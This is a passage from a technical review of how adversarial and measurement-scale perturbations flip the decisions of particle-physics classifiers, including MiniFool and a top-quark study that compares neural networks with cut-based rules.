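For noise up to twice the distance to the boundary, this is 9% with 12 features and less than $10^{-190}$ with the 3,072 inputs of a small photograph. In their experiments, only 0.17% of the vulnerable test images changed class under at least one of 2,000 such random perturbations, though this is still far more than a flat boundary would allow.

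Research on compressing neural networks offers a good model for reporting changed decisions, or flips. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) took trained networks and stored their numbers less precisely, as developers do to run them on phones. For one image network, this changed 4.07% of 7,854 decisions, but accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors while introducing 114. The other hundred or so changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Conversions that kept full precision changed no decisions, so the measurement itself added no flips. But the less precise conversion has to be calibrated on a sample of images, and two versions calibrated on different samples disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. A flip rate of 4% is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the conversion method alone. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and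 Sunderland that reports only the flips in excess of those produced by restarts and changes of software or batch size.

### Natural error and boundary error

A related theory measures distance in the features instead of the score. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, define the robust error as the share of events that a classifier gets wrong, or can be made to get wrong by a move of length at most $\epsilon$. They split it into two parts:

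$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error is the share of events the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary.

One of their examples shows that closeness to the boundary can be uninformative. A single feature runs from 0 to 1, and its range is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$ that alternate between the two classes. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but every event lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary and a robust error of 50%. Reporting that all of the perfect classifier's changed decisions were near the boundary would be true but useless, because all the unchanged ones would be near it too.

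When $\epsilon$ is small, the boundary error depends on the size of the boundary and on how densely events populate it. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study this limit. If the density $p(x)$ of all events, signal and background together, is continuous, their result gives

$$\text{boundary error} \approx \epsilon \int_{\text{boundary}} p(x)\,dA.$$

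With two features, the boundary is a curve, and the integral is its length weighted by the density of events along it. With more features, the boundary is a surface, and the integral is its area weighted in the same way. A small perturbation can therefore change many decisions if the boundary is long and winds through a crowded region, but few if it runs through an almost empty one.

The steepness of the score does not appear in this formula. A steeper score changes more when an event moves a given distance, but it also spreads the events over a wider range of scores, so fewer of them lie within a given score distance of the threshold. The two effects cancel in the product of density and average change. Someone who has only the scores still needs to know the steepness to tell how far an event would have to move to cross the threshold.

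The boundary error also allows for the worst-case shift of each event, independently of the others. A perturbation that must preserve histograms can't choose every shift independently, so the boundary error is an upper limit on the correct decisions it can make wrong with shifts of that length.

### How distant events keep the histograms in place

A perturbation can change decisions near the boundary while preserving the histograms, because most events are too far from the boundary to flip when their values change to compensate. For example, a rule that accepts an event when $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1 accepts both (1.00, 0.05) and (0.90, 2.00). If the two events exchange their values of $x_1$, the first becomes (0.90, 0.05), which the rule rejects, and the second becomes (1.00, 2.00), which it still accepts. Both histograms are unchanged and no value has moved by more than 0.1, but one decision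 has changed.

A search can lower the scores of events just above the threshold and compensate by raising the scores of distant events, whose decisions do not change. This works even for additive scores, whose class mean cannot change as long as the histograms within the class stay the same. In the worked example, a two-point loss requires lowering the scores of only the 2% of signal events just above the threshold, by 0.052. The other 98% can restore the mean by moving up about 0.001 each, which brings only 0.04% of the signal events back above the threshold.

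Compensation requires a score that depends on at least two features, because with only one, the histogram of that feature would determine the pass rate. With several features, many events far from the boundary can have, for example, the same jet momentum as an event near it, and any of these could be that event's partner.

In the search by Flek and colleagues, events that the network classifies correctly and with great confidence can offset the histogram changes caused by moving other events. A small move hardly changes the loss for such an event, so the penalty on histogram changes can determine the direction of the move. Flek and colleagues do not measure how much of the offset comes from these events.

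Bechtle and colleagues built a form of compensation into their search for vulnerabilities in Higgs-boson classifiers. By default, the search stops moving an event once its class has changed. An optional setting keeps moving such events to reduce their effect on the histograms and correlations while leaving them in the wrong class. This option is useful because a search that flips 89% of all events leaves few unflipped ones to balance them. The search does not limit how far each event can move, so the events it flips need not lie near the decision boundary.

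### Measurements of where flips occur

The top-quark study states without measurements that the changed decisions lie near the decision boundary, but researchers in other fields have measured this. A common measure of closeness to the boundary is the margin, the difference between the probabilities that a network gives to its first and second choices. For one image network in Rane's experiments, 84% of the changed decisions were in the tenth of images with the smallest margins. The margin also predicts which decisions are likely to change. Before converting any network, Rane picked the 200 images with the smallest margins from a separate pool. One conversion of another network changed the decisions on 51 of these images, but on only 10 of 200 randomly chosen images.

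The margin is much less useful for predicting which decisions will change when the perturbation is large. Some conversions caused accuracy to collapse in two of the networks, and in the worst case 98% of decisions changed. For the network with that worst case, the probability that a changed decision had a smaller margin than an unchanged one was between 0.63 and 0.84, compared with 0.90 to 0.97 for a network that mostly survived conversion. The size limit leads us to expect this, since a perturbation larger than most margins can change almost any decision.

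Perturbed inputs show the same pattern as perturbed networks. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors, then gave the edited questions to six language models. The stronger edits lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points. For every model, correct answers became wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest original margins.

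Wrong decisions also tend to change more often than right ones. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compressed language models and found that accuracy changed by at most about 2%, although up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. In one compressed model, 5.0% of the originally correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the originally wrong ones. Before compression, the average margin on the same test was 0.76 for correct answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

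With two classes, the formula for total flips explains both findings. If the score density is smooth, each class has about as many events just on the right side of the threshold as just on the wrong side. Noise therefore flips similar numbers in each direction, and accuracy barely changes. But a good classifier makes fewer wrong decisions than right ones, so the same number of flips is a larger share of the wrong decisions. At 80% accuracy, wrong decisions should flip four times as often as right ones. With more than two classes the ratio will differ, because a wrong decision can change to another wrong one.

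### MiniFool and the scan of the uncertainty scale

MiniFool, the event-by-event search by Flek and colleagues, looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes the cost

$$\lambda = \eta + \beta\,\big(P(x+\delta)-g\big)^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the average squared move in units of the uncertainty scales, $P$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class it originally predicted, and $g$ is the target for that probability, normally 0. The weight $\beta$ is normally 1. If the penalty for a move would exceed the gain from it, the search does not change the decision.

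With these settings, the objective before any move is $P^2$, which is at most 1. A perturbation with $\eta$ above 1 would therefore always increase the objective, so the root-mean-square move is at most one uncertainty scale. This limit applies to the average across features, so in an image with 784 pixels, one pixel could in principle move by 28 scales if the others did not move. The paper's version of $\eta$ treats the errors in different features as independent, but the paper notes that a covariance matrix could replace it where physicists know how the errors vary together.

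The search moves away from the network's original choice, whether that choice was right or wrong, so it can also correct the network's mistakes. It also means that the scan, which varies a common factor multiplying the uncertainty scales, needs no true labels and works on real events.

The first test used a network that recognizes handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. Each pixel's uncertainty scale was 20% of its brightness. The perturbation changed the network's label for one image from a correct 9 to a 4, with a probability of 93%. For another image of a 9, it changed the label from an 8, assigned with almost 99% confidence, to the correct 9. About 80% of the initially misclassified images received the correct label, although the search only moved away from the wrong label and nine other digits were available. The true class was evidently often just across the nearest boundary.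 In a comparison of about 200 misclassified and 200 correctly classified images, the probability of the original label also fell much faster for the misclassified ones as the factor increased.

The second test concerned IceCube, a neutrino detector with 5,160 light sensors in the ice at the South Pole. In 2024, the IceCube collaboration reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with 0.5 background events expected. Its analysis used a network to separate tau neutrinos from electron neutrinos, the most critical background. The network's input is three images of the light recorded over time, each with 60 × 500 pixels. MiniFool changed only pixels with a recorded signal, and a factor of 1 corresponded to an uncertainty of 10% of the recorded amplitude, roughly the experimental value.

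One of the seven candidates flipped at a factor below 1. The other six flipped only at a factor of about 10. That would require errors as large as the signals themselves, which the experiment rules out. In simulations, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos typically flipped at factors up to about 1, while real tau neutrinos needed much larger factors. The candidate that flipped below 1 therefore looks more like background than the other six. Flek and colleagues call the result consistent with the expected background of 0.5 events. This is a weak test, because that expectation gives a 61% chance of no background event and a 30% chance of exactly one.

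The third test used simulated CMS data and DeepJet, a network that identifies jets from bottom quarks using more than 600 inputs. Realistic uncertainties are hard to determine for so many inputs, so the test scaled all of them in the same way, and the factor has no physical meaning here. The AUC was 0.932 without perturbation, stayed close to this at a factor of 0.0002, fell to 0.887 at 0.0003 and levelled off at 0.752 at a factor of 1. The paper describes this as a simple stress test, and it cannot show whether DeepJet would be fragile under real measurement errors.

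A further test examined 200 jets that the network had assigned to bottom quarks with a probability of at least 87%, half of them correctly. The wrong decisions again flipped at smaller factors than the right ones, so a high score alone does not keep a wrong decision from flipping easily. However, the two groups were not matched by score beyond the 87% minimum. Jets with probabilities of 88% and 99.9% both meet it, but in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, the second is more than three times as far from an even split. The wrong decisions may have had lower scores, or the score may have changed faster with the input around them.

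## An experiment with perturbations kept inside measurement uncertainties

MiniFool constrains how each event moves, while the search by Bechtle and colleagues constrains changes to the histograms and linear correlations. Flek and colleagues combined both kinds of constraint in their top-quark study of May 2026. Their search allowed no feature to move by more than three uncertainty scales and penalized changes to the histograms. They ran it against networks for three common tasks in collider physics.

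### How the search works

Every feature needs an uncertainty scale, which Flek and colleagues set to a fixed fraction of the feature's size:

$$\sigma_i = f_i\,|x_i|.$$

In the top-quark task, $f_i$ is 2% for transverse momentum (the momentum perpendicular to the beam), 0.1% for the two angles that give a particle's direction, and 0.5% for impact parameters, which measure how far a particle's track passes from the collision point. Electric charge stays fixed. For a jet with a transverse momentum of 80 GeV, the scale is therefore 1.6 GeV, and the search may move the momentum anywhere between 75.2 and 84.8 GeV.

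Within these limits, the search tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$L\big(s(x+\delta),\,y\big) \;-\; 0.5\,\chi^2 \;-\; 0.5\,\big\langle z_i^2\big\rangle, \qquad z_i = \frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the event's true class $y$. The second term, $\chi^2$, measures the difference between the histograms of the original and the perturbed events. An ordinary histogram doesn't change when a value moves slightly within its bin, so the search would have no gradient to use. Flek and colleagues therefore use a soft histogram, in which even a tiny move changes the penalty slightly. The last term is the squared move in units of the uncertainty scale, averaged over all features and over a batch, the group of events that the search processes together.

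Unlike MiniFool, this search uses the true class of each event. It pushes top-quark events towards lower scores and W-pair events towards higher ones, so correcting one of the network's mistakes would reduce the loss term.

Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the slope of the whole expression in every feature of every event.
2. Keep only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1.
3. Multiply the sign by a step size $\alpha$ and by a weight $e^{-z_i^2/2}$. The weight is 1 at the original value, 0.61 at one uncertainty scale from it and 0.011 at three.
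4. Move the feature by the result. If this takes it beyond three uncertainty scales, put it back at the limit.

In the top-quark task, the search takes 20 such steps with $\alpha = 0.04$.

The signed step comes from the fast method that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (Stein, Coubez and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the reverse of training, because it adjusts the inputs to raise the loss instead of adjusting the network to lower it. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so the step is the same size however little a feature influences the score and however far the event is from the decision boundary.

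### One jet through the search

Suppose the leading jet in a top-quark event has a transverse momentum of 80 GeV, and lowering it raises the loss because top-quark pairs tend to produce harder jets than W pairs. If the search starts from the original event, both penalties are at their minimum of zero and have no slope, so the first step depends only on the loss. Flek and colleagues do not give the unit of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is measured in units of the jet's uncertainty, the first step is 0.04 × 1.6 GeV = 0.064 GeV, which lowers the jet's momentum to about 79.94 GeV.

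Some steps later the jet is at 79.2 GeV, half an uncertainty scale below its original value. The weight is now 0.88, which shortens the next step to 0.056 GeV. The penalties also affect its direction. If the loss is an average over the batch, as the squared-move penalty is, then that penalty outweighs the loss once

$$|z_i| > 12\,g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the amount by which the event's loss rises when the jet moves down by one uncertainty scale, and 12 is the number of features in the average. With $g_i = 0.06$, the jet can keep going and moves to 79.14 GeV. With $g_i = 0.03$, it would have stopped earlier, at about 79.4 GeV, and hovered there. The histogram penalty can shift this balance either way, depending on which bins have gained or lost events.

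Even if all 20 steps go down, the jet ends up only 0.73 uncertainty scales from where it started, at 78.8 GeV, so it never reaches the limit of three scales. But if $\alpha$ refers to the raw values, the first step for an angle of 1 radian, whose uncertainty scale is 0.001, would be 40 scales long, and the limit would stop it at three. Whether the search stays well inside the allowed range or goes to its edges therefore depends on the missing unit.

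### What keeps the histograms in place

Flek and colleagues require the perturbations to stay within the measurement uncertainties, leave the histograms unchanged, have no preferred direction, and preserve correlations "to all practically accessible orders". Only the first two requirements have a corresponding limit or penalty.

For the third, they rely on the squared-move penalty. That penalty limits the size of the moves but not their direction, so the histogram penalty has to prevent one-sided shifts. When describing a variant of the search, they say the squared-move penalty also keeps the average move near zero, but this would require another term, such as $\langle z_i\rangle^2$, which the formula lacks.

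Stein and colleagues trained a network to sort jets by the type of quark or gluon that produced them. One input, a signed impact parameter, tends to be positive for jets from bottom quarks, because bottom quarks form particles that travel a short distance before decaying. When the researchers applied a deliberately large signed-gradient step, light jets moved mostly towards positive values and bottom jets towards negative ones. These one-sided shifts would partly cancel in a histogram of both classes together.

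The histogram penalty in the top-quark study, as written, does not distinguish between the classes, so it could miss some drift of this kind. The published plots for top-quark events alone show no obvious shift, and a second network trained to tell original from perturbed top-quark events did no better than chance. The average shift of each feature within each class would measure this drift directly, but Flek and colleagues do not report it.

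The search does nothing to preserve correlations except keep the moves small. Flek and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and later attribute the network's losses to changes in higher-order and nonlinear correlations. The fourth requirement can therefore hold only for the correlations physicists normally look at.

### A variant that looks for small moves

The main search raises the loss as far as the limits and penalties allow. Flek and colleagues also tried an approach that Carlini and Wagner developed for images, which looks for the smallest move that produces a wrong decision. It minimizes

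$$\sum_i z_i^2 \;+\; c\,\max\big(\kappa - s\,\ell(x+\delta),\,0\big) \;+\; \text{the histogram and squared-move penalties},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds that the network gives to signal, and $s$ is +1 or −1. The middle term disappears once the log-odds favour the target class by at least $\kappa$, and from then on there is nothing to gain from moving the event further. A repeated search sets the weight $c$.

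Flek and colleagues define $s$ as +1 for signal and −1 for background. If $s$ were the event's true class, the procedure would make the network more accurate, so $s$ must be the wrong class that the search targets.

With the uncertainty scale $\sigma_i = f_i|x_i|$, a feature close to zero can hardly move. The variant also fixes this problem by replacing $|x_i|$ with 1 wherever $|x_i| < 1$.

### The three tasks

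All the events are simulated proton collisions at an energy of 13 TeV. Flek and colleagues generated them with Pythia and passed them through Delphes, a fast detector simulation that approximates the detector's response instead of following every particle through the material. For each task, they used 80% of the sample for training, 10% to decide when to stop training, and 10% for testing.

| | Top-quark pairs or W pairs | Quark or gluon jets | Missing transverse momentum above or below 60 GeV |
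|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 12 features | Up to 50 tracks with 6 values each | All tracks, with 4 values each |
| Network | Three fully connected hidden layers | Graph network | Transformer |
| Adjustable parameters | About 7,000 | About 100,000 | About 400,000 |
| Simulated sample | 100,000 events | 50,000 jets | 150,000 events |
| Search | 20 steps, α = 0.04 | 20 steps, α = 0.04 | 15 steps, α = 0.02 |

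In the first task, every event has one isolated electron or muon and several jets. The features describe this lepton and the two leading jets, and include the number of jets above 40 GeV. Only the three transverse momenta have an uncertainty of 2%. An angle of 1 radian can shift by at most 0.003 radians, while angles differ between events by whole radians. Unless the network is extremely sensitive to angles, nearly all of the change in the score must therefore come from the three momenta. With three equally influential features, shifts that all push the score in the same direction change it about 1.7 times as much as random shifts, compared with 3.5 times for twelve features.

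In a real detector, the features also depend on one another. If the second jet's momentum falls from 40.5 to 39.5 GeV, the number of jets above 40 GeV should fall by one, but the search does not enforce this. Stein and colleagues accepted a similar limitation. They left whole-number features unchanged, and when they changed a track, they did not recompute the jet properties that depend on it.

The second task is to tell whether a quark or a gluon produced a jet. Gluon jets typically contain more particles. The graph network reads up to 50 charged-particle tracks per jet, links each track to its nearest neighbours in direction, and combines information along the links. Flek and colleagues reweighted the jets so that both kinds had the same spread of transverse momentum, which prevents the network from using momentum alone. Zeros fill the empty places in jets with fewer than 50 tracks, and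 they can't move because their uncertainty scale is also zero. If the squared-move penalty averages over all 300 values here, instead of the 12 in the first task, the same weight of 0.5 restrains each value 25 times less.

The third task is to classify collisions by whether their missing transverse momentum is above or below 60 GeV. The transverse momenta of all particles in a collision should add up to zero, so an imbalance among the visible ones gives the missing transverse momentum. In these events, a W boson decays into a muon and a neutrino, and the neutrino leaves no trace in the detector. The classifier is a transformer, a type of network that can relate every track to every other.

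Each track in this task has momentum components $p_x$ and $p_y$ across the beam and $p_z$ along it. Oddly, the uncertainty is 4% for $p_x$ and $p_z$ but only 0.1% for $p_y$. Flek and colleagues say they wanted to avoid artificially distorting the momentum balance. However, a real error in the size of a track's transverse momentum changes $p_x$ and $p_y$ by the same fraction. Changing $p_x$ alone by 4% turns a track halfway between the $x$ and $y$ axes by about 0.02 radians, which is 25 times the uncertainty scale that the other two tasks allow for its angle.

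### Results for networks trained on unperturbed events

For each task, Flek and colleagues set the network's background rejection to match that of a cut-based rule, then compared its signal efficiency before and after the perturbation. They trained each network several times, with different starting values and splits of the sample, and reported the mean and spread.

| Task | Background rejection | Signal efficiency, original → perturbed | Loss of efficiency | AUC, original → perturbed | Loss of AUC |
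|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W pairs | 87.6% | 0.600 → 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.842 → 0.815 | 0.027 ± 0.001 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 49.1% | 0.794 → 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.704 → 0.692 | 0.012 ± 0.003 |
| Missing transverse momentum | 74.7% | 0.490 → 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.668 → 0.658 | 0.010 ± 0.004 |
| Top-quark or W pairs, variant search | 87.6% | 0.600 → 0.572 | 0.028 ± 0.005 | 0.842 → 0.822 | 0.020 ± 0.001 |

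All three networks lost more performance than the cut-based rules did, and the smallest network lost the most. Adding perturbed events to the training data removed most of the loss. If half of the 10,000 test events in the top-quark task are top-quark events, a loss of two points means the network misses about 100 more of them.

The efficiency losses are about three to four times their errors, and the evidence is probably stronger than that because the errors are calculated as if the original and perturbed results were independent. The perturbed events are shifted copies of the original ones, so a test sample that happens to be easy for the network is easy both times, and much of the sampling fluctuation cancels in the difference. Flek and colleagues point out the correlation but do not calculate a smaller error.

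The tasks are hard to compare by efficiency because each has a different background rejection, but the AUC provides a common scale. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The top-quark network lost 8% of its margin above that value, and the other two lost about 6% each. These losses are closer to each other than the losses in efficiency are.

An analysis with a different threshold could lose more than two points of signal efficiency. The AUC equals this efficiency averaged over all possible background pass rates, so its fall of 0.027 means an average loss of 2.7 points.

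The efficiency loss for the top-quark task is smaller than expected from its fall in AUC. If the scores in each class followed normal distributions of equal width, and the perturbation pushed the two classes together by the same amount everywhere, a fall in AUC from 0.842 to 0.815 would reduce efficiency by about 6 points at a rejection of 87.6%, three times the measured loss. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for each of the other two tasks, close to the measured 1.3 and 1.1. The perturbation of the top-quark events must therefore affect the scores unevenly and have relatively little effect near the chosen threshold. One possible reason is that the search raises each event's loss without taking this threshold into account.

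The variant search reduced efficiency more than the main search did, but reduced AUC less. The efficiency difference is consistent with the statistical errors, but the two AUC losses differ by 0.007 and each has an error of only 0.001, although Flek and colleagues consider both differences consistent with the errors. The two searches thus seem to find somewhat different weaknesses, though the feature shifts look similar in the plots. Raising $\kappa$ makes the variant fool the network more often, but it also deforms individual features more, so the fooling ratio depends partly on how much deformation one accepts.

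The overall range of 2–3% is far below the 89% that Bechtle and colleagues reached with a different task and network. This suggests that the limits on individual moves account for much of the difference, but confirming it would require a comparison on the same network.

### How the assumed uncertainties compare with real detectors

An uncertainty of 2% in a track's transverse momentum is realistic. *Measurement of event shape variables using charged particles inside jets* (2026) reports that the CMS tracker typically measures the transverse momentum of particles between 1 and 10 GeV to within 1.5%, and the transverse impact parameter to within 20–75 micrometres. Flek and colleagues describe their track uncertainties as realistic detector resolutions, but the 0.5% they assume for impact parameters is far too small. For a track that passes 100 micrometres from the beam line, it amounts to half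 a micrometre, at least 40 times smaller than the CMS tracker's resolution. The search might have found larger losses with a larger uncertainty.

Another problem is that a jet's angle around the beam, and therefore its uncertainty scale, depends on where physicists choose to put zero. A jet at 3 radians has an uncertainty scale of 0.003, but if they rotated the coordinate system so that the same jet was at 0.03 radians, its scale would be a hundred times smaller, even though the measurement would be the same.

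Jet energy resolution describes how much the measured energies of similar jets scatter. The energy scale concerns their average, so an error in it shifts all similar jets in the same direction. ATLAS's *Jet energy scale and resolution measured in proton–proton collisions* (2020) reports a relative resolution of 24% at 20 GeV and 6% at 300 GeV, and a scale uncertainty that ranges from 5% at 20 GeV to 1% for a wide range of energetic jets. A newer ATLAS measurement, *Calibration of the jet energy scale and resolution of small-radius jets* (2025), gives a scale uncertainty of 0.93–1.7% for jets between 35 and 200 GeV.

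The assumed 2% is much smaller than the resolution and similar to the uncertainty in the energy scale. But an error in the scale would not look like the perturbation, which moves some jets up and others down.

An error in the resolution would look more like it. The ATLAS resolution at 300 GeV has an uncertainty of half a percentage point. If the true resolution is 6.5% and the simulation has 6%, the simulated jets lack an independent scatter of

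$$\sqrt{6.5^2 - 6^2}\,\% = 2.5\%.$$

At 20 GeV, where the uncertainty is 1.5 points, the missing scatter could be 8.6%. Physicists therefore cannot rule out that individual simulated jets are off by 2% in either direction. But they have no reason to expect these errors to be coordinated in a harmful way, because ordinary scatter is unrelated to how a network's score changes with its inputs.

An error in a jet's momentum could imitate the perturbation only if it depended on other properties of the event. Some dependence is plausible. According to the newer ATLAS paper, a detector's response to a jet varies with quantities such as the number of tracks in the jet and the share of its energy in the hadronic calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures protons, pions and similar particles. If a simulation gets this variation wrong, its errors will differ systematically from jet to jet.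 These errors would still have to align with the network's slopes to do as much damage as the perturbation found by the search, and the top-quark study contains no evidence about how often that happens.

Fast simulation adds a further uncertainty. Comparing the original and perturbed events is fair because both come from Delphes, and ATLAS likewise compares fast-simulated samples only with other fast-simulated samples in its jet calibration. But a network learns the dependence structure of its training sample, so one trained on a full simulation could have different slopes and lose more or less efficiency. Flek and colleagues also did not test their networks on real collisions.

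### Random moves and other networks

Nachman and Shimmin had earlier applied signed-gradient steps to jets without a histogram penalty. Their networks distinguished Z-boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. They perturbed only the Z-boson jets, in ten steps, and changed each particle's transverse momentum by at most about 1% and each of its angles by at most 0.01. The signal efficiency divided by the square root of the background pass rate, which is proportional to the statistical significance of a discovery, fell by about 30%. The whole loss came from the signal efficiency, since the background did not change. The top-quark network lost only 3% of its original efficiency. The tasks and inputs differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the freedom to alter the histograms. Nachman and Shimmin's perturbations visibly changed the distribution of the jet mass.

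They also plotted the effect of random moves with the same step sizes, a baseline that Flek and colleagues do not report. In the top-quark task, where nearly all the allowed movement is in three momenta, random moves might flip about half as many decisions as aligned ones. The baseline would take little computation, since it only requires drawing each $z_i$ at random with the same spread as in the perturbed sample and counting the changed decisions.

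The search also uses the slopes of the network under attack. A simulation error does not depend on those slopes, so a fairer imitation would perturb the events using one network and test them on another. Stein and colleagues note that the samples that do the most damage to one network do not necessarily cause errors in another, so they computed new perturbations for each network they compared. Flek and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the perturbations each time they retrained a network. If they did, the reported losses come from perturbations made specifically for each network. If they reused one perturbed sample, the losses already include networks with different starting values, which would make the losses more relevant to a real simulation error.

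The losses are not guaranteed to be the worst possible either, because the search follows local slopes for only 15 or 20 steps. Nachman and Shimmin call the result of any one such attack "a lower bound for the upper bound". For the top-quark network, the worst allowed perturbation lowers efficiency by at least about two points. The variant search found a loss of 2.8 points, which suggests that the true figure is higher.

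## How threshold rules respond to the same perturbations

Flek and colleagues applied simple cut-based rules to the events they had perturbed to mislead their networks, and the rules lost less signal efficiency than the networks did. They attribute this to the simple shape of the region that a set of cuts accepts. How far that explanation holds depends on whether the thresholds apply to a single feature, several features that must all pass, or a quantity computed from many inputs.

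### One threshold on one feature

Suppose a rule accepts an event when its leading jet has a transverse momentum above 60 GeV. The share of top-quark events that pass is the fraction of their leading-jet transverse momentum histogram above 60 GeV. A perturbation that leaves this histogram unchanged cannot change the pass rate, even if it changes how the features depend on each other.

Individual decisions can still change. If one top-quark event has a leading jet of 60.5 GeV and another has one of 59.5 GeV, exchanging the two values moves each by 1 GeV, which is less than the uncertainty scale of about 1.2 GeV assumed in the top-quark study at this momentum. The first event now fails and the second passes, so the pass rate stays the same. In general, equal numbers of events must cross the threshold in each direction. A rule can therefore have a fooling ratio well above zero even when its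 efficiency does not change.

A single threshold can be very fragile if perturbations can change the feature's histogram. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2019) gives an example with ten data points. One threshold classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that small moves can reduce its accuracy to zero. A threshold on another feature classifies seven correctly under any move of the same size. But if the moves also had to preserve each feature's distribution within each class, the first threshold would keep its 80% accuracy.

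This guarantee holds only if the histogram is unchanged within each class, because signal and background events can swap values without changing a pooled histogram. The threshold must also fall on a bin edge. If a bin runs from 58 to 62 GeV, events can cross a 60 GeV threshold without changing the histogram.

### Several thresholds that must all hold

Suppose the rule also requires the second jet to have a transverse momentum above 40 GeV, and this jet has 50 GeV in the first event and 35 GeV in the second. Before the exchange, the first event passes both cuts. Afterwards, it fails the 60 GeV cut, while the second event passes that cut but still fails the 40 GeV cut. The rule therefore selects one fewer event, although neither histogram has changed. Events that fail another cut anyway can keep the histograms unchanged, much as events far from the decision boundary can for a network.

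The Fréchet bounds limit how far this can go. If 80% of events pass one cut and 70% pass another, the share that passes both can be anything from 50% to 70%. It is 56% if the features are independent. For any number of cuts with separate pass rates $p_i$, the joint pass rate $P$ satisfies

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\; P\;\le\;\min_i p_i .$$

The lower limit applies when no event fails more than one cut, and the upper limit when every event that fails any cut also fails the strictest one. Ten cuts that each accept 95% of events could together accept anywhere from 50% to 95%, so a long list of cuts can be quite sensitive to dependence.

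Small perturbations cover much less of this range. Consider again the two standard normal features whose correlation in signal events falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A rule that requires both to be positive accepts a share

$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi}$$

of the signal, which falls from 33.3% to 31.5%. The product rule, which also accepts events with two negative values, fell from 66.7% to 63.1%. The cuts lose half as many percentage points, but both rules lose about 5% of the signal they used to accept.

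The background has the opposite correlation, so the share of it that passes both cuts rises from 16.7% to 18.5%. With equal numbers of signal and background events, the accuracy of the cuts falls from 58.3% to 56.5%. Both rules lose 21% of their advantage over guessing, and the cuts lose fewer percentage points in this example only because their advantage was smaller to begin with.

Cuts avoid one of the mechanisms that hurt networks, in which small moves in many features add up in the score. An event near the boundary of a set of cuts is usually close to only one threshold, and moving its other features doesn't bring it any closer. To change the classification, a perturbation only has to move that one feature in the right direction, which a random move does half the time. The exceptions are events that narrowly fail several cuts, since the rule accepts them only if all of those features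 move.

### Thresholds on quantities computed from many inputs

A cut on a sum can again be sensitive to correlated perturbations that leave each feature's distribution unchanged. For example, missing transverse momentum is calculated from a sum of individual momenta, and as with the sum of 12 features, the histograms of those momenta do not determine its distribution.

Suppose an event has 50 tracks, each with a momentum component of 1 GeV along one axis and an uncertainty of 4%. If each component shifts by its uncertainty, the total changes by 2 GeV when all the shifts have the same sign, but typically by only 0.28 GeV when their signs are random and independent. A rule with a single threshold on the total is therefore sensitive to correlations among the shifts in all 50 tracks.

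Ratios can behave similarly. The girth of a jet is the average distance of its tracks from the jet axis, weighted by transverse momentum. Two tracks of equal momentum at distances of 0.05 and 0.15 give a girth of 0.100. Raising both momenta by 2% leaves the girth unchanged, but raising the outer one and lowering the inner one by 2% gives 0.101, which could cross a threshold.

Physicists can remove this weakness by checking a histogram of the computed quantity. If the distribution of missing transverse momentum stays the same within each class, the pass rate of a threshold on it cannot change. The same is true of a network's score, which is also computed from many inputs. But a score has no physical meaning outside the network, while many analyses use missing transverse momentum and can share the work of calibrating it. The search by Flek and colleagues penalizes changes in the histograms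 of input features but not of computed quantities.

### The cut-based rules in the experiment

In the top-quark task, the rule applies the two momentum cuts discussed above and requires more than two jets. In the missing-momentum task, the rule adds up the transverse momenta of all charged tracks, reverses the direction of the sum, and accepts the event if the sum's magnitude exceeds 60 GeV. It does not correct for pile-up, the particles from other collisions that the detector records at the same time. In the quark–gluon task, the rule uses the number of tracks, the girth and a measure of how unevenly the tracks share the jet's momentum.

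| Task | Cuts: signal efficiency, original → perturbed | Cuts: loss of efficiency | Cuts: loss of background rejection | Network: loss of efficiency | Network loss minus cut loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark or W pairs | 0.394 → 0.394 | 0.000 ± 0.004 | 0.000 ± 0.002 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.020 ± 0.006 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 0.571 → 0.563 | 0.008 ± 0.005 | 0.007 ± 0.004 | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.005 ± 0.006 |
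| Missing transverse momentum | 0.405 → 0.401 | 0.004 ± 0.003 | 0.003 ± 0.003 | 0.011 ± 0.004 | 0.007 ± 0.005 |

The last column combines the published errors as if they were independent. Under that assumption, only the top-quark task shows a clear difference between the network and the cuts. Flek and colleagues describe the degradation of all three networks as significantly larger than that of the cuts, which is a stronger claim than these errors support.

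As with the network losses, however, the published errors are probably too large because they ignore the overlap between the two samples. Suppose a rule accepts about 57% of 10,000 signal events, and the perturbation removes 120 of the accepted events and adds 40 others. The efficiency falls by 0.008. Treating the samples as independent gives an error of 0.007, but counting only the 160 changed decisions gives about 0.0013. Errors calculated this way might show that the networks really did lose more in the other two tasks, and might also show that the cuts' small losses are real. Calculating them requires the numbers of events removed and added, which the study does not report.

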